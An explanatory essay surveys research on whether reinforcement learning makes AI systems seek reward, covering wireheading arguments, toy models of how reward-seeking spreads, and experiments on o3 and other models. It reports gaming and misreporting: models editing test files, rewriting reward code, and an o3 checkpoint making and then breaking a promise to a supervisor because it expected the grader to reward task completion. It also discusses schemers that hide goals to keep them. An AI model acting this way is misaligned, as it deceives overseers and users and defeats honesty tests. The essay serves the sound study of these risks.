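An agent can learn its goal from observation without valuing the observation itself. For example, the simulated taxi of Cui and colleagues treated viewers' faces only as evidence. Cohen and his co-authors discuss a related approach, inverse reinforcement learning, as one possible way to avoid the problem, though they have concerns about it and the other approaches they discuss.

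Cohen thinks the conclusion is likely in practice but not inevitable, and has designed agents for which one of the argument's assumptions fails. A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model of the world predicts, so it tends to avoid doing anything radically new. Another agent maximizes only the reward it receives before its human operator leaves a sealed room, so it has nothing to gain from the world outside. Both designs are possible because engineers can choose a planner's time horizon and its attitude to risk.

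### Rewarding a step as if it were the destination

Cohen's box is always right, but in practice engineers often use a reward function learned from human choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong when people's choices reflect what they expect to happen later. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A learned reward function that doesn't distinguish these cases may treat eating vegetables as an end when it is only a means to health.

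We can translate the example's three states into a job for the assistant, which comforts bereaved people one after another. Each new person needs an average of 100 days of ordinary conversation, worth 0 a day, before they can face a painful talk that ends in a first faint smile. The day of that talk is worth −1 because the talk hurts. The assistant can then either help the person recover, which is worth 100 and brings the next person, or repeat the painful talk day after day.

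Helping people recover earns 99 over an average of 102 days, or about 0.97 a day. Suppose the learned score gives the faint smile 5 instead of −1, because it is a sign of coming recovery. Helping people recover then scores about 1.03 a day, while repeating the painful talk scores 5 a day. An assistant that maximizes this score will keep the first person grieving and faintly smiling forever, at a true value of −1 a day, which is the worst possible average.

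Marklund and colleagues prove that in their three-state example even a slight mixing of means and ends leads to this worst result, if the final reward is large enough and hard enough to reach again. They trace the mixing to a common method of reward learning, in which people compare short clips of behaviour. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in each clip. If they actually prefer the clip that ends in the more promising state, and each clip shows a single step, then even with unlimited data the learned reward equals the promise of each state, up to a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes present value and promise.

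Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment that trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. Climbing a ladder is a step towards getting a key, and the function gave high reward for going up it. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive handwashing. It keeps persuading its patient to hold off washing for a minute, but never builds up to the longer periods that would cure them, because it would get no more reward from a cured patient.

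A smile is usually a result of contentment, not a means to it, so the theorem doesn't cover every reward for smiling. It is most relevant when judges favour a smile because of what they expect to follow it, as they might with someone who is grieving. Marklund and colleagues caution that their theorem about slight mixing applies only to the three-state example and that their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings. The results describe the best policy for a faulty score. Turner can argue that model-free training might never find that policy, but a planner that uses the score to compare its options will look for it directly.

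### Rats, people and the electrode

Both sides appeal to animals, the only capable planners trained by something like reward that anyone has observed for long. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and found that the rats would repeatedly press a lever to switch on the current. Later experimenters gave hungry rats a short daily session in which they could press for food or for current, and some chose the current until they starved.

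The rat experiments show that an animal can keep repeating a learned behaviour at the expense of what it needs, but they don't show that planning leads to this. A rat presses the lever by accident, the current reinforces the press, and the rat presses again. Turner had this sequence in mind when he advised keeping the reward button away from a young AI. The experiments didn't test whether a rat that understood the electrode in advance would plan how to get one.

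People can make such plans but mostly don't. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and people usually say they would refuse to get in. Turner takes this sort of refusal as evidence that reward creates other values, which then guide people's choices. Herd, who researched dopamine, thinks people do optimize for reward but do it badly. In Herd's view, when people imagine entering the machine, the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid that it outweighs all the pleasures they would have inside. A better planner would add up its future rewards more accurately, so Herd expects a more capable AI to pursue reward more strictly than people do.

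This explanation is hard to test because it treats refusing reward as a miscalculation about reward. Another participant in the discussion objected that highly intelligent people often give up their own satisfaction for something they care about more, and that nobody has shown this is a mistake. Herd knew of no study that directly addresses whether people optimize reward.

In a 2026 presentation, de Font Reaulx suggests that biological reward signals give natural agents evidence about a hidden quantity, roughly how valuable things are, and are not themselves the goal. If so, someone who knows that an electrode is producing their pleasure can discount it, as a driver ignores a fuel gauge they know is stuck on full. In Cohen's terms, people keep the distal hypothesis even though they know how to fool the signal. That would make them an exception to the third assumption, but it wouldn't show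 how to build an AI that shares their bias.

Cohen's interviewer also raised the example of evolution and genetic fitness. Cohen replied that evolution is a slow and clumsy optimizer that can select based only on lives animals have lived. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have made men eager to donate. A training procedure with a good model of the world could invent such situations and train an agent on them before they arose. This is a real difference, but engineers could also use these invented situations to penalize an assistant for forcing people to grin.

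Herd doubts that wireheading will decide how things turn out. An AI would have to plan extensively before it could wirehead safely, and any other motives it had, such as concern for people's well-being, would affect those plans. That may be true of an AI that scores outcomes in several ways, as people seem to, but the planner with the smile detector scores them in only one way.

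## Why might a capable language model come to aim at its reward anyway?

A language model learns about reward before RL begins, which undermines Turner's argument that an agent will form other goals first. Its pretraining text probably includes RL textbooks, papers about agents that cheat, advice on pleasing examiners, and stories about machines that would do anything for a higher score.

Suppose engineers build the smile-trained assistant from a language model and have it write out its reasoning before it speaks. A man complains that his printer has jammed again. In one attempt, the assistant writes that he sounds tired and that the paper tray is probably at fault, then tells him how to fix it. In a second attempt, it writes that a camera is probably scoring his expression, so it should explain the tray and finish with a joke. If the man smiles only at the joke, the update makes everything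 in the second attempt more probable, including the sentence about the camera.

An RL update can directly strengthen only thoughts that occur, and pretraining makes it possible for a model to think about graders from the start of RL. Whether these thoughts become more common depends on how often they occur at first, whether they accompany higher scores, and how much of what the model learns on one task carries over to others.

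### Turner's revised view

Turner's argument about timing seems to fit people, who value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But in 2022 he admitted that he hadn't analysed what would change if the agent began as a pretrained language model, and in December 2025 he withdrew the argument.

He gave three reasons for now considering reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. The most direct is that if a model sometimes has reward-seeking thoughts, RL can reinforce them in the way his essay describes. He also worries that because pretraining text often depicts clever AIs as always chasing reward, a model that comes to regard itself as a clever AI may do the same. Finally, language models have proved easier to steer than he expected, so he thinks developers could easily make one that prioritises reward. They could tell it to, or they could instruct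 it to maximise a numerical reward, collect its answers, and train it on them with the instruction removed.

The ease of steering shows only that someone could build a reward optimizer on purpose. The other two reasons concern whether one might appear by accident, and they have different remedies. Removing stories about reward-seeking AIs from the pretraining text should help if stereotypes are the cause, but if RL is reinforcing a useful way of thinking, the model may still learn it without the stories.

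Turner still predicts that standard RL will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to show an RL-trained system that meets his definition, choosing reward over the task more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks. The system must not have been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. It must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. For a further prediction, he asks for evidence that the behaviour doesn't come from stereotypes, such as a replication in a model that has never read about AI.

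These conditions are strict enough to exclude an assistant that thinks about the smile detector before every remark and then always tells a joke. Turner's prediction could therefore come true even if models that habitually reason about their graders became common. Most recent theory concerns this looser kind of reward-seeking.

### Learning to do whatever scores well

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) credits the idea of a reward-seeker to Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. In 2022 Cotra, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagined a company that trains a very capable model on many kinds of task and rewards it according to human ratings. The raters sometimes make mistakes, such as missing a flaw or preferring an answer that agrees with what they already believe. Whenever they do, a model that predicts what the raters will reward earns more reward than one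 that is simply honest and helpful.

Cotra concluded that the easiest way for such a model to score well is to understand its training and do whatever the training rewards, which she called "playing the training game." Her warning did not depend on the model wanting reward for its own sake, since a model that played the game for some other reason might also want to escape human control.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who also worked at Open Philanthropy, centered a long 2023 report on the difference between a model that wants reward as an end and one that seeks it only as a means. The second model might seek reward because, for example, a high score protects its real goals from being changed and so helps it gain power later. Carlsmith calls only this second model a schemer. The two may behave identically throughout training, but Carlsmith thought honest tests would reveal more about the first,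 since people can offer it reward for showing what it would do.

Cotra explains why a capable model could gain by thinking about its graders, but not how much it must gain, or how often it must already think about them, before such thoughts become dominant.

### A model of how reward-seeking spreads

Alexander Meinke of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research built a small mathematical model of this process in *Physics of RL* (2026). Meinke loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward, as an end or as a means, and acts accordingly across a set of environments. An environment here is a type of task together with its grader. The model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two groups, those that contain reward-seeking reasoning and those that do not. The average reward in one environment is then

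R = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of attempts with reward-seeking reasoning, a is the average reward of those attempts, and b is the average reward of the others. Meinke calls a the reward-seeking skill and b the local skill, because the other attempts rely on habits that may work in only one environment. The difference a − b is the skill gap.

Training then changes all three quantities. If it follows the slope of R, they change at these rates:

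rate for p = p(1 − p) × (a − b)

rate for a = α × p × a(1 − a)

rate for b = β × (1 − p) × b(1 − b)

The rates apply to the log-odds of each quantity (for p, the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), which keeps every quantity between 0 and 1. The share of reward-seeking grows when its attempts earn more than the others and shrinks when they earn less. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the assistant uses it. The learnabilities α and β measure how quickly each skill improves with practice, relative to how quickly p changes.

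Suppose the assistant thinks about the smile detector in 1% of its attempts. Those attempts get a smile 80% of the time and the others 50% of the time, and both learnabilities are 1. Reward-seeking has a 30-point advantage, but its share grows at a rate of only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003. The rate for the local skill is 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.25, which is more than 80 times as high. When the ordinary attempts also get smiles 80% of the time, the share of reward-seeking is still close to 1%. After that, the ordinary attempts do better and the share declines.

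In a single environment, a rare motive can lose even though it works better at first. Meinke finds that it can win if it starts with an advantage and the local skill improves too slowly to catch up, or if it starts level and its own skill improves very quickly.

### Why variety could matter

When a model is trained in many environments, training in one can affect its behaviour in another, which Meinke calls transfer. A skill specific to one environment may be of little use in another, but learning to consider what the grader rewards could be useful in both.

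If each environment passes on a tenth of its update to every other, and all N environments are alike, the effective push on a shared pattern is

1 + 0.1 × (N − 1)

times what it would be with one environment. With 101 environments, the push is 11 times as strong. A local skill that doesn't transfer gets no such help.

For the assistant, 101 environments would still not be enough for reward-seeking to take over. If both the habit of thinking about the detector and the skill of doing so transfer at this rate, the share of reward-seeking rises from 1% to about 1.1% before the local skills overtake it. With 1,001 environments, the push toward reward-seeking is 101 times as strong, and its share passes 90% while the ordinary attempts are still getting smiles only about 75% of the time.

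The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win. While p is small, the outcome in this example depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the strength of the push. If the assistant started out thinking about the detector in 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, reward-seeking would need about ten times as many environments to win. Meinke's simulations follow a similar pattern. Meinke plots the smallest number of environments in which reward-seeking wins against the share it starts with, and the plot is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

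Training in more environments favours reward-seeking if it already has an advantage, or if the assistant's skill at it improves or transfers well enough to give it one. But if thinking about the detector made the assistant awkward and earned it fewer smiles, the added variety would make that habit disappear faster.

Real environments also differ from one another. Meinke simulated this by scattering environments through an abstract space, with more transfer between close neighbours than between distant ones, and by randomly varying the starting skill and learnability in each. The simulations used between 1 and 10,000 environments, scattered in three different ways. Reward-seeking still increased with variety, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills. Meinke adjusted the scale of each space to make the results comparable, so the absolute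 numbers of environments mean little.

### What the toy model leaves out

Meinke calls several of the assumptions strong and unrealistic. The model treats reward-seeking as one quantity and sorts attempts into two groups, although a real train of thought might mention both the man's bad day and the camera. It simply adds up the transfer from different environments. It also assumes that the two skills develop independently and that either approach could eventually earn the maximum reward. Reward-seeking reliably earns more reward only if the AI can work out what the grader will reward and developers don't penalise the extra words it uses to do so.

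The independence of the two skills is especially doubtful. An assistant that has worked out that a camera is scoring the man's expression still has to know how to fix his printer. Meinke notes that if local skills also improved reward-seeking attempts, but reward-seeking skills did not improve local attempts, reward-seeking would win more easily. A commenter on the post drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar dependence. The commenter argued that skills are hard to learn, so if reward-seeking rests on local skills, it would be better to improve those skills further than to learn an extra layer of reasoning. The same commenter thought that if reward-seeking transferred very well and local skills did not, reward-seeking should win however rare it was at the start, because it could reach the same performance with less learning.

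These conclusions differ because Meinke's model includes no drawback to reasoning about the grader. For a language model, the drawback of writing an extra sentence about the grader may be small, but whether it improves the answer is an empirical question.

In another reply, someone, apparently Mallen, welcomed the idea of learnability. Thinking explicitly about reward might lead an AI to try better strategies and apply what it learns elsewhere, even if the thinking doesn't help at first. But Mallen thought it quite plausible that narrower motives do this better. For example, an assistant that cares about printers might notice a worn roller that an assistant thinking about the camera would miss.

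Varied training also strengthens skills unrelated to reward-seeking. One reader pointed out that arithmetic transfers well and has nothing to do with wanting reward. Meinke agreed, and guessed that most of the abstract reasoning skills developers hope for are like this. More varied training could produce a model that is better at reasoning in general, a model that thinks more about its graders, or both.

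Byrnes asked how the model would apply to an AI trained to keep a user healthy, with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and number of steps. The AI might take control of the reward signal, force the user to exercise forever, or suggest sensible exercise and cheer them on. Byrnes first took Meinke to be distinguishing the first of these AIs from the other two. Meinke replied that even the sensible coach could be a reward-seeker if it thinks about the grading process and acts on its conclusions. Byrnes then objected that Meinke was conflating whether an AI plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can change.

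Forced exercise resembles paralysing people's faces into smiles, and an AI could plan to do either while taking its reward rule as fixed. Meinke's reward-seeker might do neither, because it might try to work out what a good grader would want in the present situation. So even if we knew that varied training produces reward-seeking in Meinke's sense, we still wouldn't know whether the assistant will tamper with the detector or with people's faces.

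Meinke also regards reward-seeking as necessary for deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training to protect goals its developers would reject. A reader disagreed, giving the example of an AI that is trained to promote dumbbells but learns to promote dumbbells with arms attached. It might hide this aim in order to get more of them, without thinking about reward. Meinke answered that an AI trying to keep RL from changing its goals has to reason about how RL assigns reward, but accepted that an AI only trying to pass a safety evaluation and stay in use does not need to.

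### From toy models to training runs

Meinke doubted that anyone could test the theory on existing training runs, because each assumption would be too hard to examine separately. Meinke proposed starting with small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap. They would first fine-tune a model to think about reward more often, then train it on single environments and measure how much transfers to others. They would also train it on several environments at once to see whether it then needs less of a head start, as the theory predicts.

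Others have found that a simple equation can work on a large run, at least for visible behaviour. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a model's behaviour before and after RL. How often the model did something before RL helped to predict how often it would do so afterwards, but RL could change the rate dramatically. Predictions improved when they also used the advantage that each behaviour had under the reward function. The equation is

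change in log-weight per batch = κη × π × Ā

where π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage, and κη is a constant for the training method. A behaviour in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 1 therefore gains as much weight as one in 10% of attempts with an advantage of 0.1. The Beam researchers fitted the constant to a single run and compared the predicted gains in reward with the actual ones. The equation also predicted accurately how changes to the reward function would suppress misbehaviour.

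This supports the general idea that a behaviour's starting share and advantage largely determine how it spreads. The equation is harder to apply to a motive, because researchers can count jokes but can count thoughts about the grader only if the model writes them down or there is some other way to detect them.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how RL can spread traits that its reward doesn't target. They compare these to the floppy ears and spotted coats that appeared in silver foxes after the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred them only for tameness. A trait is anything a researcher can score, such as whether an answer agrees with the user. Its average level T changes according to the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection:

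ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Here s is an answer's trait score, and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait become more likely. The other term covers changes in the score of the same answer, and it is zero for any trait researchers can read directly from the text.

Suppose 10% of the assistant's attempts mention the camera, and an update makes each of those 20% more likely. Such attempts will then make up 12% of the total, and the covariance is 0.02. The result is the same whether thinking about the camera caused extra smiles or merely occurred in attempts that got them. The same is true of Meinke's skill gap, which compares average rewards regardless of what produced them.

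Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested one of the four answers. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run.

They then gave the trained models 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models from the 10% and 25% runs did not, nor did models trained without hints. A hint that is right half the time beats a random guess among four options, so a policy that followed it could get more reward than one that guessed. RL taught the models to defer to a stranger even though the reward correctly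 described what the researchers wanted.

The Price estimates differed from the final measured changes by less than 0.033 on average in every condition. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a larger model while it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively generally became less active. Most of this change occurred in the first three to five updates, although the model's answers kept improving after that.

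These close matches are less impressive than they may look, because the Price equation follows from algebra and calculating ω requires the policy after the update as well as the one before it. The experiments show that researchers can use samples to account for a change that has already happened. Soubki and colleagues say that the equation does not forecast the rest of a training run, and they did not measure reward-seeking. They suggest lowering the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait, but penalizing written thoughts about the grader might only stop the model from writing them.

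In December 2026, Teun van der Weij, Meinke and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team verified the framework across RL pipelines. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

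The condition about computation matters because Meinke's toy model adds training whenever it adds an environment. Suppose instead that 101 environments split the training that one used to receive. Each local skill then gets 1/101 of the original push, while a pattern with one-tenth transfer gets 11/101. Both grow more slowly than before, but the shared pattern still gets 11 times the push of each local skill. Verifying that the framework accounts for how traits spread is useful, but it does not by itself confirm that greater variety makes models seek reward.

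### Other motives that earn as much

Even if thoughts about the grader spread, the model might not want reward. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) uses Meinke's framework to separate actions from motivations, and urges humility about predicting the effects of training that targets motivations.

Reward-seekers belong to a wider group that Mallen, at Redwood Research, calls fitness-seekers, meaning AIs that aim at something closely tied to whether training selects their behaviour. Such aims include getting reward, having their behaviour reinforced, and being the version that the company decides to use. Mallen argues that reward-seeking seems plausible because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it requires no unnecessary reasoning about means. Other kinds of fitness-seeking share both features, so anyone convinced by the case for reward-seekers should take other fitness-seekers seriously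 too.

Any of these aims could explain the assistant's remark that a camera is probably scoring the man's expression. Neither Meinke's p nor the Beam equation distinguishes between these aims unless they lead to different behaviour in training.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggests in a footnote that a schemer might do slightly worse than an AI with honest motives, because it would sometimes take a chance to defect. Over a long run, that small difference could let honest motives gain ground even if they started out much less common.

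For the assistant trained only on smiles, wanting smiles is another motive that can compete with reward-seeking. In Meinke's model, training in varied environments favours whatever is useful in all of them. A commercial language model may have to pass tests in one task, score well with a reward model in another and win a game in a third, so caring about what the grader rewards can help in all three. But if every environment uses the same smile detector, wanting smiles can transfer just as well as wanting reward, and it doesn't require the assistant to know that it is being trained.

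## Have trained models been found to aim at their reward?

In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that some language models change their behaviour to suit whatever they believe their grader rewards, even when their users or developers want the opposite. This tendency grew over one large training run. The experiment is the best evidence so far that RL can make a model serve its grader, but it doesn't show that any model wants reward in Turner's strict sense, and a test of a different model didn't find the same effect.

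### Pleasing the companion or pleasing the trainer

An assistant that wants to please its companion usually tells the same jokes as one that wants to please its trainer. To distinguish the two, a test needs a case in which the companion and the trainer want different things and the assistant knows it.

The easiest way to create such a case is to state the trainer's preference in the prompt, but capable models often suspect a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a model that followed the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that. Another model thought the grader's stated preference was a trap and followed the developer's preference instead. Judged only by their answers, both models would seem to put people's preferences ahead of the grader's, although the first was trying to please a grader.

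A model's written reasoning only partly shows whether it is aiming at reward. The team asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (a copy saved late in training) for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. The researchers chose this example because it was so clear. Across their tests, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of attempts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so they took some of those actions without mentioning a grader. Also, when a model does mention reward, it may only mean doing well.

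An earlier experiment tested for tampering, which avoided the problem of reading motives. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded progressively worse kinds of cheating, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had never been able to alter in training. It rewrote the code in some trials, but far fewer than 1% of them.

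Turner counts this rarity in favour of his forecast. The experiment also gives his critics some support, since practice at milder cheating carried over to a kind of cheating that training had never rewarded. But a test for tampering can miss most of what is in dispute. For example, an assistant that tells whatever jokes the trainer likes, at its companion's expense, serves its grader without tampering with the computer.

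### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a program that scores a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. To measure reward-seeking, they changed a model's beliefs about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed. They count a model as believing a claim if it answers questions and acts as though the claim were true.

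To run this experiment on the smile-trained assistant, engineers would make two copies of it. They would teach the first that the trainer rewards puns and that companions prefer anecdotes, and teach the second the reverse. Then they would ask both copies for jokes. If the first copy told puns 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the trainer's favour. An assistant that followed its companions' preference would produce a gap in the other direction, and one that ignored both preferences would produce no gap.

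The actual experiment used Python programming in place of jokes. The researchers picked three matters of style on which nothing much depends: whether to build a list with a compact one-line expression, called a comprehension, or with a loop; whether to put text in single or double quotes; and whether a program should catch errors and carry on or stop at once. If the grader G prefers a style f and another authority D prefers its opposite, the gap is

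gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − rate of f (G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

The team usually converted each rate p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), before subtracting. A model that already uses double quotes 97% of the time has little room to use them more, and log-odds make a small change near 0% or 100% comparable to a larger one near 50%.

The researchers added the second authority because, in preliminary experiments, they taught models the preference of only one authority, and the models adopted the preferred style no matter whose it was. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might write the comprehensions a grader prefers because it assumes that users like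 them too. Putting the two authorities in conflict rules out this explanation.

The grader was an automated OpenAI program that scores code during training. The other three authorities were the worldwide community of people who program with language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European Union law, the "Digital Code Clarity Act", which served as a control because no model has much reason to follow it. The four authorities make six pairs, three of which include the grader. The remaining pairs show whether a model has simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

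To instil the beliefs, the team had a language model write thousands of fake articles, memos, transcripts and training manuals, then finetuned each copy to predict this text, much as in pretraining. In one transcript, an OpenAI employee reports that the chief executive thinks double quotes reflect the company's core values. A model that met such a claim in a prompt would probably not believe it. Each authority had about 4,600 documents and almost exactly the same amount of text. The documents described only what each authority liked and never showed an AI acting on it, because a model might then have copied the behaviour without caring about any authority.

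### Checking the method on models with known loyalties

Nobody knows in advance whom a commercial model is trying to please, so the team first tested the method on models trained to please a known authority. They finetuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. For instance, when it set the grader against the users, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour.

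On the other three sets of coding tests, however, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader over the users when the two conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and separate checks had found that the user-pleasing version learned its loyalty less firmly than the other two. Their explanation is plausible, especially as this version favoured the users more than the original model did, but it leaves some doubt about what any single gap means. If one authority's documents happen to be more believable or memorable than another's, every gap between them will be skewed. The study's main findings are more reliable because they compare models that read the same documents, so such a flaw should affect both.

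### The trend during o3's training

The team had access to four checkpoints, from early to late, of an RL run that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities. None had received safety training, which comes later and teaches a model to be honest and refuse harmful requests. The team finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions, and gave them 14 sets of coding tasks. Four sets came from the validation. In the other ten, the model had to write code in a morally awkward situation, such as filing a safety report for an airline whose readings all exceeded the legal limit. The team scored only the style of this code, not how the model handled the moral problem.

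On average over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If RL had merely made o3 more obedient to anyone it had read about, those gaps should have grown too.

According to the team's statistical model, the probability that the average gap grew rounds to 1.000 for each pair that includes the grader. For the other pairs it ranges from 0.623 to 0.980. These figures account for chance in the sampled answers but not for variation between RL runs, and there was only one run. The growth was clear on the short Python tasks, but on a set of ethical dilemmas the gap between grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

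Each copy was finetuned only once, so a fluke in one run could have affected the gaps. To measure how much results vary between runs, the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the final rates fell between 82% and 86%. The narrow range is reassuring, although the five runs shared most of their documents and used an earlier recipe.

The most serious rival explanation is that the late checkpoint was no more inclined to act on the grader's preferences, such as its taste in quotation marks, but recalled them more often. Its written reasoning mentioned the fake documents much more often than the early checkpoint's did. Among the longest reasoning samples on the ten added tasks, the share that mentioned them rose from roughly 1% to 11%. The researchers recalculated the gaps using only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled who preferred what. The gaps with the grader still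 grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. But on the added tasks this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and in several cases none, so the check is weak.

Other explanations fit the results less well. The late checkpoint reasons at greater length, but the trend also appeared among answers of similar length. All four checkpoints answered accurately when asked directly what each authority preferred. The late checkpoint found the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the difference was about the same for every authority. Better recall of the documents may well explain part of the trend. But a model that remembers the documents better should also remember better what users and leaders like, so recall is a weaker explanation for why the pairs without the grader changed so little.

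### Would it keep a promise?

The experiment with quotation marks tested a harmless behavior, so Højmark and colleagues repeated it with honesty. They taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only with a certain editing tool, but to get the necessary permissions, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

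| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high with the first belief as with the second for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early one. In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and mark an unfinished task as failed, and it made the promise and broke it. The team selected this example too, but the reasoning often made the choice explicit.

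Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as it did with the first belief, so the documents did not turn an honest model into a liar. It mostly stopped breaking the promise once it learned that the grader rewards honesty. Both beliefs made the early checkpoint more honest than before, probably because the documents contain so much about honesty. The experiment therefore shows that the model's honesty had come to depend heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. For anyone who tests models for honesty, this is worse than finding that the documents made an honest model lie, because a test that looks like a test of honesty may make the model behave more honestly than it otherwise would.

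The same pattern appeared again when a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports for a regulator. The difference between the two beliefs was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. But the honesty experiments compared the grader only with OpenAI's leadership. They had no comparison such as users with leadership, so they are weaker evidence than the style experiments against the possibility that the late checkpoint had become more responsive in general to what it had read.

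### Models that had learned to cheat

Turner's answer to most reports of models cheating on programming tests is that the models may be gaming the specification out of habit, without any interest in reward. Two models from Redwood Research made it possible to check this. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by RL on programming tasks with automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

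Højmark and colleagues gave these models and their unmodified originals the same fake documents about coding style. On short Python tasks where the choice was between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader's preference was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap grew from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly, which fits its larger change.

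A habit of editing test files would not explain why a model writes loops for a grader that favors loops. The documents never mentioned test files, and the coding styles had nothing to do with cheating. So at least in gpt-oss-120b, RL that rewarded one kind of cheating seems to have strengthened a broader tendency to find out what the grader favors and produce it. This counts against the view that such cheating is always a narrow habit. The evidence from Kimi K2.5 is weaker, and on the promise-keeping task, where the team again scored only coding style, Kimi K2.5's gaps were small or negative, with wide margins of error.

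### No such effect in Olmo 3

On 4 December 2026, vigji reported an attempt to replicate the study during ARENA, a training course in AI safety research. The attempt used Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program can check whether each answer is right. RLVR did not make Olmo 3 favour its grader.

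| Model | Versions compared | How researchers instilled the beliefs | Change in favour of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Early and late in one RL run, without safety training | Finetuned all parameters | Grew on average over 14 sets of tasks |
| gpt-oss-120b | Before and after RL that taught it to cheat | Trained a small add-on | From 33 to 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Before and after RL that taught it to cheat | Trained a small add-on | From 2 to 15 points |
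| Olmo 3 | Before and after RLVR | Trained a small add-on | None found |

The small add-ons in the table are adapters, sets of extra parameters that researchers can train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Training adapters takes less computation than full finetuning and may change the model less deeply. But adapters alone can't explain the result, because gpt-oss-120b had a large gap with them too.

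A difference in the amount or kind of RL is a better candidate. OpenAI was trying to make a leading commercial model as capable as possible, and its run probably involved far more RL, on more varied tasks, than an open research model like Olmo received. Both amount and variety should matter if theories of how reward-seeking spreads are right. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* gives some evidence that amount matters. It reports that Olmo 3.1 differs from its predecessor, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, only in having about three more weeks of RLVR, yet remarks roughly twice as often that it may be under evaluation. Noticing a test is different from trying to please the grader, but both depend on thinking about graders. Running the contrastive experiment on Olmo 3.1 would be an obvious next step.

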